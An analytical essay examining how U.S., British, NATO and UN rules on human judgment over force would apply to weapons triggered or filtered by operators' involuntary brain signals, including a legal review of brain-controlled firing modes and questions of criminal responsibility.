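In 2012, the United States became the first country to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that the design of a weapon must let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 phrase without clarifying it. Readers had misunderstood the 2012 directive in opposite ways. In War on the Rocks, a writer whose Pentagon office prepared the 2023 version recalls that advocacy groups suspected a secret stock of killer robots, while many officials believed the directive banned autonomous weapons.

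The central rule requires that a weapon's design leave room for human judgment, but it does not require anyone to exercise that judgment before each attack. More specific provisions require people who authorise or operate the weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. They also require the armed services to certify that operators' training prepares them to exercise judgment, and testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

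Implicit signals fit these provisions badly. The controls must make clear "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform", but a P300 is not an action an operator performs, and training cannot teach an operator to withhold one. Operators must also get clear feedback on the system's status. The Navy-funded flight simulator loosened a safety limit in response to the operator's gaze, without any visual cue. On an armed aircraft, that would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

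Testing would be difficult too. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change requires appropriate new testing. A decoder's settings differ from one operator to the next, and some decoders need recalibration within hours. Testers could examine every new calibration, which would be slow, or approve the calibration procedure and accept that nobody has tested the particular decoder in use.

The directive also sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend ships, bases or vehicles against objects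 such as incoming missiles. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review.

This is how the six uses of a signal would probably fare:

| Use of the signal | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Change the pace of work | Allowed, if the operator can see what the system has changed |
| Filter information | Allowed, if the operator can still make an informed decision |
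| Label targets | Allowed in a semi-autonomous weapon, if an operator then selects the target |
| Stop or correct a machine | Stopping is allowed, but switching to another target would need a new selection by an operator |
| Fire a weapon | Depends on whether an operator has already selected the target |
| Serve as a record | Allowed, and useful for the requirement that personnel can audit the technology |

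Suppose the operator of four drones deliberately selects a truck, and the software waits for a brain response before it releases the missile. The weapon could still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition lets software handle the "timing of when to fire" at a selected target. If a child ran into view, the operator's surprise could release the missile. Another provision should prevent this, because it requires a weapon to end an attack or obtain "additional operator input" if it cannot complete the attack as the commander and operator intend. But the directive does not define operator input, so a designer might argue that the brain response qualifies.

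Now suppose that the operator selects nothing and the target is determined by the operator's brain response. A manufacturer could claim that the operator had selected it, since the glossary defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement and does not mention intention. That claim should fail because a semi-autonomous weapon may use software to find and rank targets only if "operator control is retained over the decision to select individual targets", and a P300 is involuntary. If the missile hit something the operator did not intend to attack, the strike would count as an "unintended engagement" under the directive.

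A careful reviewer would therefore treat this weapon as autonomous. But the three senior officials might never see it, because a programme that considers its weapon semi-autonomous only has to document that conclusion and follow the ordinary procurement rules.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it could fail to cover an adaptive display that hides a video feed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors, analysis and strikes should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, a display that adapted to the operator's brain activity could have to meet the same standards for controls and testing as the weapon it serves. The directive also exempts munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance with a laser. A missile that followed the operator's gaze might seem to fit this exemption, although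 people often move their eyes without meaning to.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The Pentagon left the directive unchanged in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's March review of the policy (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. There is no clear public sign that the Pentagon had issued it by early December.

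The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not use the phrase "human judgment". It requires the new directive to ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". Here "deliberate" describes how the armed forces acquire AI, not how a person decides to attack. AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A drone that fired in response to an operator's P300 could meet this definition if someone watched the results and adjusted the threshold afterwards. If the new directive replaced judgment with controllability, it would offer much less protection than the current one.

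A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect people if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. For implicit signals, a small update would be enough. The Pentagon could specify that an operator selects a target, or provides input, only through a deliberate act.

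Congress may write some of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a stronger requirement than allowing them to do so. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, which should include a decoder's output if it helped choose the target.

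As Liang describes them, none of these requirements specifies how a person must express a decision. The committee did prohibit the use of autonomy and AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, reserving that decision for people. It could have set a similar limit on implicit signals. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which also makes it Pentagon policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

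Better wording would also need people to enforce it. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. A study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials also admitted that some AI weapons and projects do not closely follow the guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Senate draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office more to check in the same year that the proposed budget would cut its funding by two-thirds.

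### British and NATO teaming doctrine

The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), presents human-machine teams as a source of military advantage. It advises planners to find the best mix of crewed and uncrewed platforms and to balance human and machine thinking across tasks. The right balance may change during a mission, and measuring the operator's workload is one way to decide when to shift it.

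*Human Augmentation* (2021), a later study by the same ministry's concepts centre and the German armed forces' planning office, is more relevant to operator monitoring. It treats the person as a platform, like a vehicle or an aircraft, whose performance armed forces need to understand before they can improve it. It also discusses brain interfaces. Both documents are meant to guide planning, and neither authorises a weapon.

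British policy on weapons is more restrictive, although its wording varies. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the main phrases. *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, a 2022 policy, promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight".

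"Involvement" is the easiest of these words to satisfy with an implicit signal, since an operator whose brain response releases a missile is involved. "Oversight" suggests more, that someone is watching and can step in. The 2022 policy also allows control through limits set in advance, without real-time supervision. QinetiQ's experimental cockpit, where pilots chose their level of automation on the ground, worked partly this way.

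However, one of the policy's ethical principles requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". This is more useful here than anything in the American directive, because a designer would have to name the brain response as the means of control and explain how someone controls a weapon with a reaction they cannot choose or suppress.

NATO's principles for military AI call for appropriate judgment and care and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". A commander could accept responsibility for a weapon that fires on brain responses, so the responsibility requirement alone would not guarantee that anybody had judged a particular attack. *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2020 report by a NATO research group, covers "dynamically adjustable collaboration", in which people and machines redistribute work as conditions change. Operator monitoring could help with that, but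 a good method for redistributing work does not determine which decisions should stay with people.

### Meaningful human control at the UN

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 called for such control over individual attacks. Governments began expert talks in Geneva the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Many diplomats liked the phrase because almost nobody would object to it, but they disagreed about what it required.

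*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2015) gives an influential definition with three conditions. Operators must make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons". They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful. They must also have effective control of the weapon through proper design, testing and training. An implicit signal can't meet the first condition by itself, because a response that occurs before the person has decided anything is not a conscious decision. It might help with the other two, for example by showing that an operator has not looked at an important warning.

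The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. Their tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for what it does.

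This definition is more favourable to operator monitoring because it does not require a deliberate command for every action. A drone that stopped when its operator noticed a child might track human reasons better than one that waited for a key press. But an error response may reflect surprise rather than a moral objection, so a drone that followed it could track the wrong thing. Tracing is harder still if neither the operator nor the engineers can explain why the decoder reacted.

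Noel Sharkey puts more weight on deliberation. He ranked human control in five levels, from a person who deliberates about the target before starting an attack to a machine that attacks without human involvement. The second-lowest level is a machine that selects the target and gives a person limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey considers this inadequate because of automation bias. A weapon that treated the absence of an error response as approval would be worse, since the operator could not produce that response at will.

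Governments have also disagreed about whether one standard can cover every weapon. The United States argued in a 2018 working paper that no fixed level of human judgment suits all situations and that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A ship's crew can't examine every incoming missile, but officers who plan a strike on a building usually have more time. Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against clearly military targets, such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. AI is likely to extend their use to more kinds of targets and more crowded places, where a flexible standard is harder to defend.

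Supporters of a common standard worry that "appropriate" lets each government approve its own practice. In September 2025, 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement at the Geneva talks. The disagreement is partly about how much control people need and when they must exercise it. Those can reasonably vary, but what counts as a decision need not. A crew that deliberately switches on a missile defence system and an officer who deliberately approves one strike make very different decisions, but both know what they are authorising.

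The texts from the international talks on autonomous weapons do not distinguish between deliberate and unwitting human involvement. In 2019, governments endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which states that human-machine interaction "may take various forms" and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. The principle is meant to ensure compliance with international law, but it does not exclude interaction in which the person does not know they are contributing. A 2025 working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and described autonomous weapons as able to identify or select a target and engage it without intervention by a human user. The draft did not require that intervention to be deliberate.

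Negotiators can still add such a requirement. On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted to spend five years on a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also opposed binding rules.

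### Support for judgment or a substitute for it

Much in these texts supports operator monitoring. Directive 3000.09 requires controls that let operators make informed decisions, and an overloaded or exhausted operator may be unable to make one however good the display is. The armed services certify operators' training in advance, but that certification doesn't show whether an operator is still fit to decide after 20 hours awake. A reliable monitor could prompt the commander to send that operator to rest or to slow the drones until the operator catches up. On this reading, a commander who ignored a reliable warning would be taking less care than the rules require.

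The argument depends on monitoring being reliable, but Smith and colleagues' models predicted comprehension poorly even in a simulator. The argument therefore better supports using monitoring to warn that an operator may not understand the situation than to confirm that they do.

The same official words could also describe a system that nobody directed. A company could sell a drone whose software proposes vehicles as targets and fires when the operator's P300 crosses a threshold. It could tell the Pentagon that an operator had selected each target, the British ministry that the system had human involvement, and diplomats that the drone was not autonomous because a human intervened. If officials accepted these claims, the drone could avoid the rules for autonomous weapons because of a signal that gave nobody control over it.

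Officials would probably reject such a crude proposal, and no armed force is known to be considering one. A less visible version that uses labels like those from the Army's opportunistic sensing is more likely. If a database labelled vehicles as "operator-identified" targets because soldiers had glanced at them, a weapons programme could later treat them as targets an operator had selected. Each office might follow its own rules without anyone noticing that the label's meaning had changed.

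A rule could prevent this by allowing a weapon to attack only within limits deliberately authorised by a person who knew what they were permitting and could refuse. The ship's crew could comply by switching on the defence system for a particular threat, while a strike on a building would normally need its own approval. The rule should not mention hands or buttons, because someone might deliberately give a command by voice or, with a dependable enough decoder, by thought. A glance, a surprise response or a normal workload reading would not count as authorisation, though any of them could be a reason to pause an attack.

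## A weapon fired by a brain response: the legal review

There is no public evidence that any armed force has a weapon that fires in response to a brain signal, but many states would have to consider the legality of such a weapon before building one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon, and Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that it applies in peacetime as well as in war. Gregor Noll (2014) writes in *Weaponising Neurotechnology* that states keep the content of these reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any government has considered brain signals.

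Denise Koecke carried out a legal review of such a weapon in *Merging man and machine* (2025), published in the International Review of the Red Cross. She compares two ways to control an armed ground vehicle through a brain implant. In Mode A, the soldier turns the vehicle's camera, finds a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. The computer recognises this mental command and the machine gun fires. In Mode B, the soldier watches a rapid series of pictures of the vehicle's surroundings, one every 200 to 500 milliseconds. When the soldier's brain responds to a target, the gun fires at once. The soldier can disconnect from the system at any time but cannot hold back a particular shot.

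Koecke calls both modes illustrative and accepts that such weapons may never exist. *Neurotechnology Military Domain A Primer* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also describes the legal implications of military neurotechnology as theoretical for now. Mode B is plausible, though, because it is close to DARPA's threat warning system with a gun in place of the label. Koecke concludes that Mode A is lawful and that Mode B is unlawful however carefully a soldier uses it.

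### The soldier as part of the weapon system

Article 36 covers weapons and other means of warfare, so Koecke first asks whether the soldier has become one. She concludes the soldier is not a weapon, because a weapon is an instrument. Someone with a gun fused to one hand would still be a person using a gun, and the soldier can disconnect in either mode.

However, Koecke does count the soldier as part of a weapon system, which is a means of warfare. She prefers the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's definition of a weapon system, which includes the people a weapon needs in order to work, to a common one that covers only the parts that cause injury. She finds the common definition too narrow because a machine gun spinning on top of a blindly steered vehicle fires the same bullets as one in a soldier's hands but is far more dangerous to civilians. The vehicle's gun needs a particular soldier because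 it fires only for the one whose brain is connected to it, whereas anyone can fire a captured rifle. In Mode A, the soldier's brain replaces a button, and in Mode B it also replaces the computer that picks the target. The soldier is still a combatant and has all of a combatant's duties.

Reviewers could probably skip this step, since the vehicle, gun and decoder already form a new weapon. But if the operator is part of the weapon, reviewers can't approve the decoder for all operators at once. In the experiments on drone operators and image viewers, decoders worked much better for some people than for others. A system that was safe with one soldier might be unsafe with the next, so a change of operator could require a new review.

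An implant also complicates surrender. Soldiers normally gain protection from attack by laying down their arms, but they can't lay down a device inside their heads. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, propose an off switch that the soldier controls and a way for captors to check that the device has stopped transmitting. Otherwise, enemy troops might shoot a surrendering soldier because they assume the soldier could still call in a strike.

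### From the moment of command to the veto

Koecke then considers distinction and proportionality. The gun fires ordinary bullets at particular people, so the only doubt is whether its operator can apply these rules. Koecke borrows an example from Noel Sharkey in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. In Mode A, the soldier can hesitate and look around, whereas in Mode B the soldier's brain response to the first glimpse of the rifle could fire the gun.

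Koecke cites the Army Research Laboratory's HIVE project, in which people viewed a rapid series of pictures and had to respond to armed figures but not unarmed ones. Median error rates ranged from 5 to 12 per cent, depending on the set-up. If 10 of the 100 people in a street were armed and the same error rate applied to everyone, then at 5 per cent the gun would fire at nine or ten armed people and four or five unarmed ones. At 12 per cent, it would fire at about nine armed people and 11 unarmed ones.

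Koecke uses "meaningful human control" as shorthand for the operator's ability to make sure attacks follow the law, not as a separate legal test. In Mode B, this means control over the operator's own brain response, which determines when the command is given.

A supporter of Mode B could reply that thorough testing makes such control unnecessary. In a simulator, the system would record which targets the soldier's brain picked out, and the soldier would then judge the same scenes calmly. If the brain responses and the judgments almost always agreed, the army could predict lawful results without a decision before each shot. Koecke answers with Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions. An army can't meet a constant duty with a test before deployment. Letting the same soldier decide consciously is also an obvious and feasible precaution.

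Koecke uses Jonathan Kwik's three-element model to work out what supervision requires. The soldier must understand the mission and how the system reacts to their brain. The soldier must be able to choose not to use the weapon where it is unsuitable, such as in a crowded village. During the operation, the soldier must be able to adjust the weapon's limits and call off an attack. Mode B meets all of these conditions except the last. Disconnecting can prevent the next shot, but the soldier has no time to veto the current one. Koecke argues that without a veto, the soldier cannot ensure that attacks are lawful, so Mode B violates distinction and proportionality and fails the review.

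She acknowledges an objection to her use of Article 57, which is that the duty of constant care may belong to the law on individual attacks and not to the review of weapons. A state could then lawfully develop and buy Mode B, though its commanders would still have to judge each use. The objection has some force, because even a weapon without a veto might be lawful against drones approaching a base in an empty desert. But a weapon review considers normal or expected use, and an army that sends out a gun to find people on the ground should expect it to encounter civilians. A state that relied on the desert example would have to restrict the weapon to such places.

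Koecke is too quick to approve Mode A. She argues that it poses no legal problem because the soldier decides consciously, but the decoder can misread the decision. In the cursor test Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, the software misread about 30 per cent of imagined movements. A soldier wondering whether to shoot may picture pressing the button. If the decoder can't distinguish that thought from a command, Mode A too will sometimes fire without a decision. Implants should work better than electrodes on the scalp, but reviewers would have to measure how much better. A separate arming switch would be a sensible precaution.

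### Whether proportionality needs language

Noll, a professor of international law at Lund University, objects to weapons like Mode B for a different reason. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Applying the rule means imagining harm that has not happened yet and comparing things with no common unit, such as three lives and a bridge. Noll argues that this takes reasoning and language, which is why commanders discuss attacks with legal advisers. A fast unconscious response may be enough to perceive a person, but he doubts that it is enough to recognise that person as a lawful target, which means comparing what one sees with legal criteria.

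Koecke replies that soldiers in combat do not debate with themselves either. She cites the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which treats proportionality as largely a matter of common sense and good faith and allows a fairly broad margin of judgment. She leaves open whether someone could judge proportionality subconsciously, but objects that the soldier could not guide, predict or veto the result.

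Her reply describes shooting under fire realistically, but it doesn't answer much of Noll's argument. A soldier who returns fire within a second relies on training and orders that other people discussed beforehand, and can usually give reasons afterwards that others can question. A P300 contains no reasons, and it doesn't reflect anything the picture leaves out, such as a family behind the wall. When officers plan a strike on a building, they have time to meet Noll's standard and should. A sentry facing a gunman can only meet something closer to Koecke's, which still requires the ability to hold fire.

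Noll also suggests that the law assumes that perception and thought occur in the same body. He cites a DARPA-supported study in which a computer combined the brain signals of several people viewing pictures shown in rapid succession. The combined signals performed better than one person's, but no single person had both seen the pictures and made the decision. Requiring both in one body seems too strict, because a commander who approves a strike based on an analyst's report has not seen the target either. The report is acceptable because the commander can question the analyst. Nobody can question a pool of brain signals, so the example supports Noll's point about language better than his point about bodies.

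### The timing of awareness

Koecke says that the brain responds about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the soldier sees the target, and that this response precedes awareness. Many consciousness researchers would dispute the second claim. The P300 occurs in this time range, and they disagree about whether its main part, the P3b, marks the moment when a sight becomes conscious or reflects what the brain does with it afterwards.

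According to global workspace theory, a sight becomes conscious when the brain makes information about it widely available to other processes. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes the P3b as a proposed sign of this step. Hajilou and Bowman (2026), in *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces*, support a link between the P3b and awareness. They showed 14 students streams of 18 faces, much like the picture streams in Mode B, at 133 milliseconds per face. People do not consciously perceive most pictures in such a stream, but a striking one breaks through to awareness and evokes a P300 or another distinctive response. The students' brains responded differently to the faces of lecturers they knew than to those of strangers, even though they were looking for a different face. On this account, a soldier who produces a P300 has probably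 noticed something.

Other researchers place awareness earlier. Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, asked people to count moving rectangles while a face made of lines appeared in the background. They told some participants about the lines, some about the face and the rest about neither, then analysed the 85 whose perception matched what they had been told. Brain activity in those who noticed the lines began to differ at about 190 milliseconds, and seeing a face added another difference from about 233. The researchers found no significant difference in the P3b. *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* also reports experiments in which the P3b did not change with the degree of conscious perception.

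Neither view supports the claim that the P300 comes before awareness. A decoder could use earlier brain activity, but it would then have less information. In the experiment by Marathe and colleagues, responses to armed and unarmed people differed mainly between 400 and 600 milliseconds.

Koecke's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Mode B fails because the soldier does not choose the response, whether or not the soldier is conscious of the target. A soldier can be aware of a man with a rifle without having decided to shoot him. If awareness begins after 250 milliseconds and the gun fires after 500, the soldier has a quarter of a second to understand the scene and object to the shot, but just pressing a button takes about half a second.

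### A delay with a cancel button

A designer might try to fix Mode B by adding the veto it lacks. After the brain response, the gun would turn towards the target and give the soldier three seconds to cancel by pressing a button. This seems to satisfy Koecke's standard, because the soldier could supervise each attack and abort it.

Whether three seconds is enough depends partly on the number of alerts. At one picture every 200 milliseconds, the soldier sees 300 pictures a minute. If 2 per cent of them trigger the gun, the soldier needs 18 seconds to check the six alerts. If 10 per cent do, the 30 checks take 90 seconds for each minute of pictures. The system would have to pause the stream for every check, since nobody can study one picture while watching for the next target.

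Noll expects people who review such decisions to be reluctant to overrule the system. They may believe that brain science makes its picture of the battlefield especially objective, and they know that their own thinking slows the system down. This reluctance is a form of automation bias, and a short countdown would make it worse.

The design should therefore depend less on the length of the delay than on what happens if the soldier does nothing. If the soldier is distracted or wounded, or the enemy jams the radio link, a gun with a cancel button fires, while a gun with a confirm button does not. Koecke's veto standard does not clearly separate the two designs, but only the confirm button requires the soldier to authorise the attack. It makes Mode B a search aid and leaves the decision to the soldier, as in Mode A.

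According to Noll, a review that allowed people to apply the law would remove the time advantage the weapon was built for. But this advantage may not exist, since the decoders in the Baxter experiment and HRL's system took longer than a typical button press. An implant could provide a clearer signal but could not read a response before the brain produced it. Koecke also writes that the brain reacts to a target much faster than any computer could. That claim is out of date, since image-recognition software can now process dozens of pictures a second.

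### Accuracy and relative disadvantage

Koecke's argument against relying on tests depends on the assumption that a soldier's involuntary response can never comply with the law better than the same soldier's deliberate choice. If it could, the duty of constant care might favour Mode B.

The drone-camera experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that "never" is too strong. When an AI gave wrong advice, a classifier using participants' early EEG was right more often than their majority vote, but not more often than the best of them.

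That is still a poor reason to let the signal fire a gun. Baker and colleagues propose having people think again when the EEG conflicts with their answer. This would keep the extra information and the deliberate decision, so it is a better precaution than either mode alone. The case is harder when there is no time to look again, such as when a gunman is about to fire into a crowd. A late decision could then lead to more deaths than a hasty one. Mode B would have to be faster than a deliberate shot and accurate enough to avoid hitting the crowd, and no published system is close to meeting both requirements.

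Koecke also argues that an army that renounced Mode B would be at no relative military disadvantage, because the law would forbid the enemy from using it too. Suppose that both sides need one second to fire and that Mode B would halve this. If both adopt it or both renounce it, neither gains an advantage. But if one side ignores the ban, the other takes half a second longer to fire.

Second, she argues that an army can't use the pace of combat as an excuse if its own choice of weapon caused the faster pace. This argument applies to the first side to adopt Mode B but not to an opponent that adopts it in response.

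Cheating on a ban is a realistic worry. UNIDIR warns that fear of falling behind could lead states into an "enhancement race" with fewer safeguards. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because the same implant might run Mode A during an inspection and Mode B in battle.

A real disadvantage would weaken Koecke's argument, since military considerations help determine which precautions are feasible. It would not defeat it, because an enemy's violations do not release a state from its duties to civilians under the Protocol. The state could also respond in ways that do not require it to shoot at people because of an involuntary response, such as with better armour, decoys or automatic defences against incoming missiles.

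### Signals that filter, slow or stop

Koecke's conclusion covers a signal that starts an attack. It does not make every use of involuntary signals unlawful, and many uses would not need a weapon review. Lubell and Al-Khateeb say that monitoring purely for medical care, for example, might not need one. But they think a system that scans for threats may need a review of its accuracy, because its data can influence a decision to attack.

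A filter can therefore fall within the review even though it does not fire a weapon. If an adaptive display hides a video of people next to a target, the operator can still veto the strike but sees no reason to. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, which is difficult if the system has hidden the evidence. Reviewers should test what the filter removes as well as how accurately it reads the operator's workload. Using the P300 only to rank pictures for careful inspection later raises fewer problems, provided that someone also checks a sample of the low-ranked pictures.

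Slowing the pace, as in Wilson and Russell's experiment, usually gives the operator more time to apply the law. Gielas argues that such monitoring could support distinction and proportionality by preserving the conditions people need to make lawful decisions. The legal risk is indirect, for instance if a slower aircraft has to attack from a worse position.

The lack of a veto is not a problem for a signal that can only stop an attack, because a person must still decide to start it. Koecke's reasoning might support such a signal. If a detector of error responses became reliable and cheap, armed forces might have to use it as a feasible precaution. This duty is a long way off, because current detectors would cause too many needless stops.

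Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe a more difficult case, in which information also flows from the machine to the brain. An AI analyses what a soldier's eyes take in and detects a threat the soldier has missed. It sends a warning directly to the soldier's brain, much as a comrade might shout that there is an enemy to the left. The soldier turns and fires. As in Mode A, the soldier gives the command, but Lubell and Al-Khateeb think it unrealistic to expect soldiers to question a system designed to make them react faster. The soldier could end up simply carrying out the AI's decision and be in the loop only in a technical sense.

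The warning could also be biased. If the AI was trained on data from wars in only one region, it might associate certain ethnic groups with the enemy. A soldier can ask a comrade what they saw, but might mistake the AI's signal in the brain for their own thought. Lubell and Al-Khateeb want reviewers to examine how the system affects the soldier's actions, and soldiers to be trained to recognise what comes from the AI. Koecke's approval of Mode A should therefore not extend automatically to a version with such warnings, because a soldier can still give a deliberate command based on information they had no chance to question.

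### Proposals to restrict brain interfaces

A global ban on military brain interfaces would be simple, but Gielas notes that critics consider it disproportionate because it could delay devices for people with neurological disorders. She suggests a narrower model, the 1995 protocol that outlawed lasers designed to blind people without banning military lasers in general. States could similarly prohibit especially risky interfaces, such as implants, or forbid the use of any interface to control a weapon directly.

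Neither option matches the legal problem well. A ban on implants would still allow Mode B with an EEG cap, and would rule out Mode A, which may need an implant to be reliable. A ban on direct control of weapons would cover both modes, which may be acceptable because a trigger does the job of Mode A more simply for most soldiers. A ban limited to involuntary signals that start attacks would fit Koecke's argument best, but it would be the hardest of the three to verify.

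International talks have barely begun to address the subject. UNIDIR reports that UN discussions of neurotechnology have mostly concerned human rights and ethics, though the topic came up briefly at a Security Council briefing in 2024. It expects brain-controlled weapons to complicate the talks on autonomous weapons, where governments already disagree about human control. A 2020 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called for a treaty on thought-controlled weapons, but UNIDIR considers entirely new international processes premature. It gives more immediate attention to export controls, which the United States and the European Union have begun to explore. These could slow the spread of components, but they would not restrict a country that makes its own, and they could obstruct medical research if drawn too broadly.

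Gielas also proposes that governments make their own military funding depend on rigorous trials and on features that help distinguish combatants from civilians. Special boards, which do not yet exist, could certify interfaces that reduce civilian harm, and developers of certified interfaces could receive faster approval or easier exports. A board that measured only average accuracy might certify Mode B if it performed well in a simulator, so boards would also have to check who authorises each attack.

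Gielas also reports a proposal from R. Roland Nadler, Tade Spranger and colleagues for patent offices to look for potential social harm and alert regulators early. Some patents would be easy to spot. Koecke cites one, held by DARPA and Duke University, that lists weapon systems among the devices that brain signals could control. HRL's patents would be harder to assess. They describe how to label a picture, so an examiner would have to guess whether someone might later connect the label to a gun.

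## Who is responsible, and what monitoring records can prove

A weapon can pass its legal review and still kill the wrong people. Investigators then have to work out who is responsible under legal rules that differ for individuals, commanders and states. Suppose a commander sets a drone to attack any missile carrier its software finds, unless the operator presses a cancel button within five seconds. The software mistakes a civilian van for a missile carrier. The operator does not press the button, and the drone's bomb kills a family of four. The log from the operator's EEG cap shows ten minutes of high workload and, 300 milliseconds before the bomb's release, a response that the decoder classified as an error-related potential.

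### The operator

Criminal guilt normally requires both a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. *Brave New World* (White, 2008), a law student's article on brain-controlled weapons, finds the act requirement in American, French and Islamic law and gives two reasons for it. Courts had no way to prove what someone was thinking, and punishing people for thoughts they never acted on seems unfair. A weapon that records brain activity may make thoughts easier to prove, but it does not make punishing people for thoughts alone any fairer.

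The drone operator did nothing, so a prosecutor would have to argue that doing nothing was a crime. That requires a duty to act and a real chance to do so. An operator whose job is to cancel wrong attacks probably has that duty, but five seconds may not have been a real chance. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, does not define the criminal act. According to White, its drafters wrote a definition but dropped it because they could not agree on when a failure to act should count as a criminal act.

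If the brain response had released the bomb, the case against the operator would be weaker still, because nobody can hold back such a response. A prosecutor might then point to an earlier choice, such as switching on the weapon. Courts have convicted drivers who knew they were prone to seizures and drove anyway.

The required state of mind is a bigger obstacle. Article 30 of the Statute, in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". For the war crime of wilful killing, the operator must also have known the facts that made the victims protected civilians. An operator who honestly mistook the van for a missile carrier did not know those facts, and Article 32 allows such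 a mistake to exclude guilt.

White notes that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted serious recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Judges at the International Criminal Court have since mostly read Article 30 more narrowly. The operator therefore probably committed no war crime, though a national military court could still convict for a lesser offence such as negligent dereliction of duty. The workload readings might help the defence in such a case, because an overloaded operator may miss something despite taking care.

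### The commander, the developer and the state

Article 28 makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. It applies if the commanders knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Negligence can therefore be enough to make a commander guilty, but not an operator. But the commander is not responsible under this article if the operator committed no crime.

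A prosecutor could instead accuse the commander directly, because Article 25 covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. This would fit a commander who fielded the drone knowing that it would kill civilians. The case is less clear if the commander knew that one attack in a hundred would hit the wrong vehicle. The risk in any single attack is small, but we would expect about ten such errors over 1,000 attacks, so the answer may depend on whether a court considers each attack separately or the campaign as a whole.

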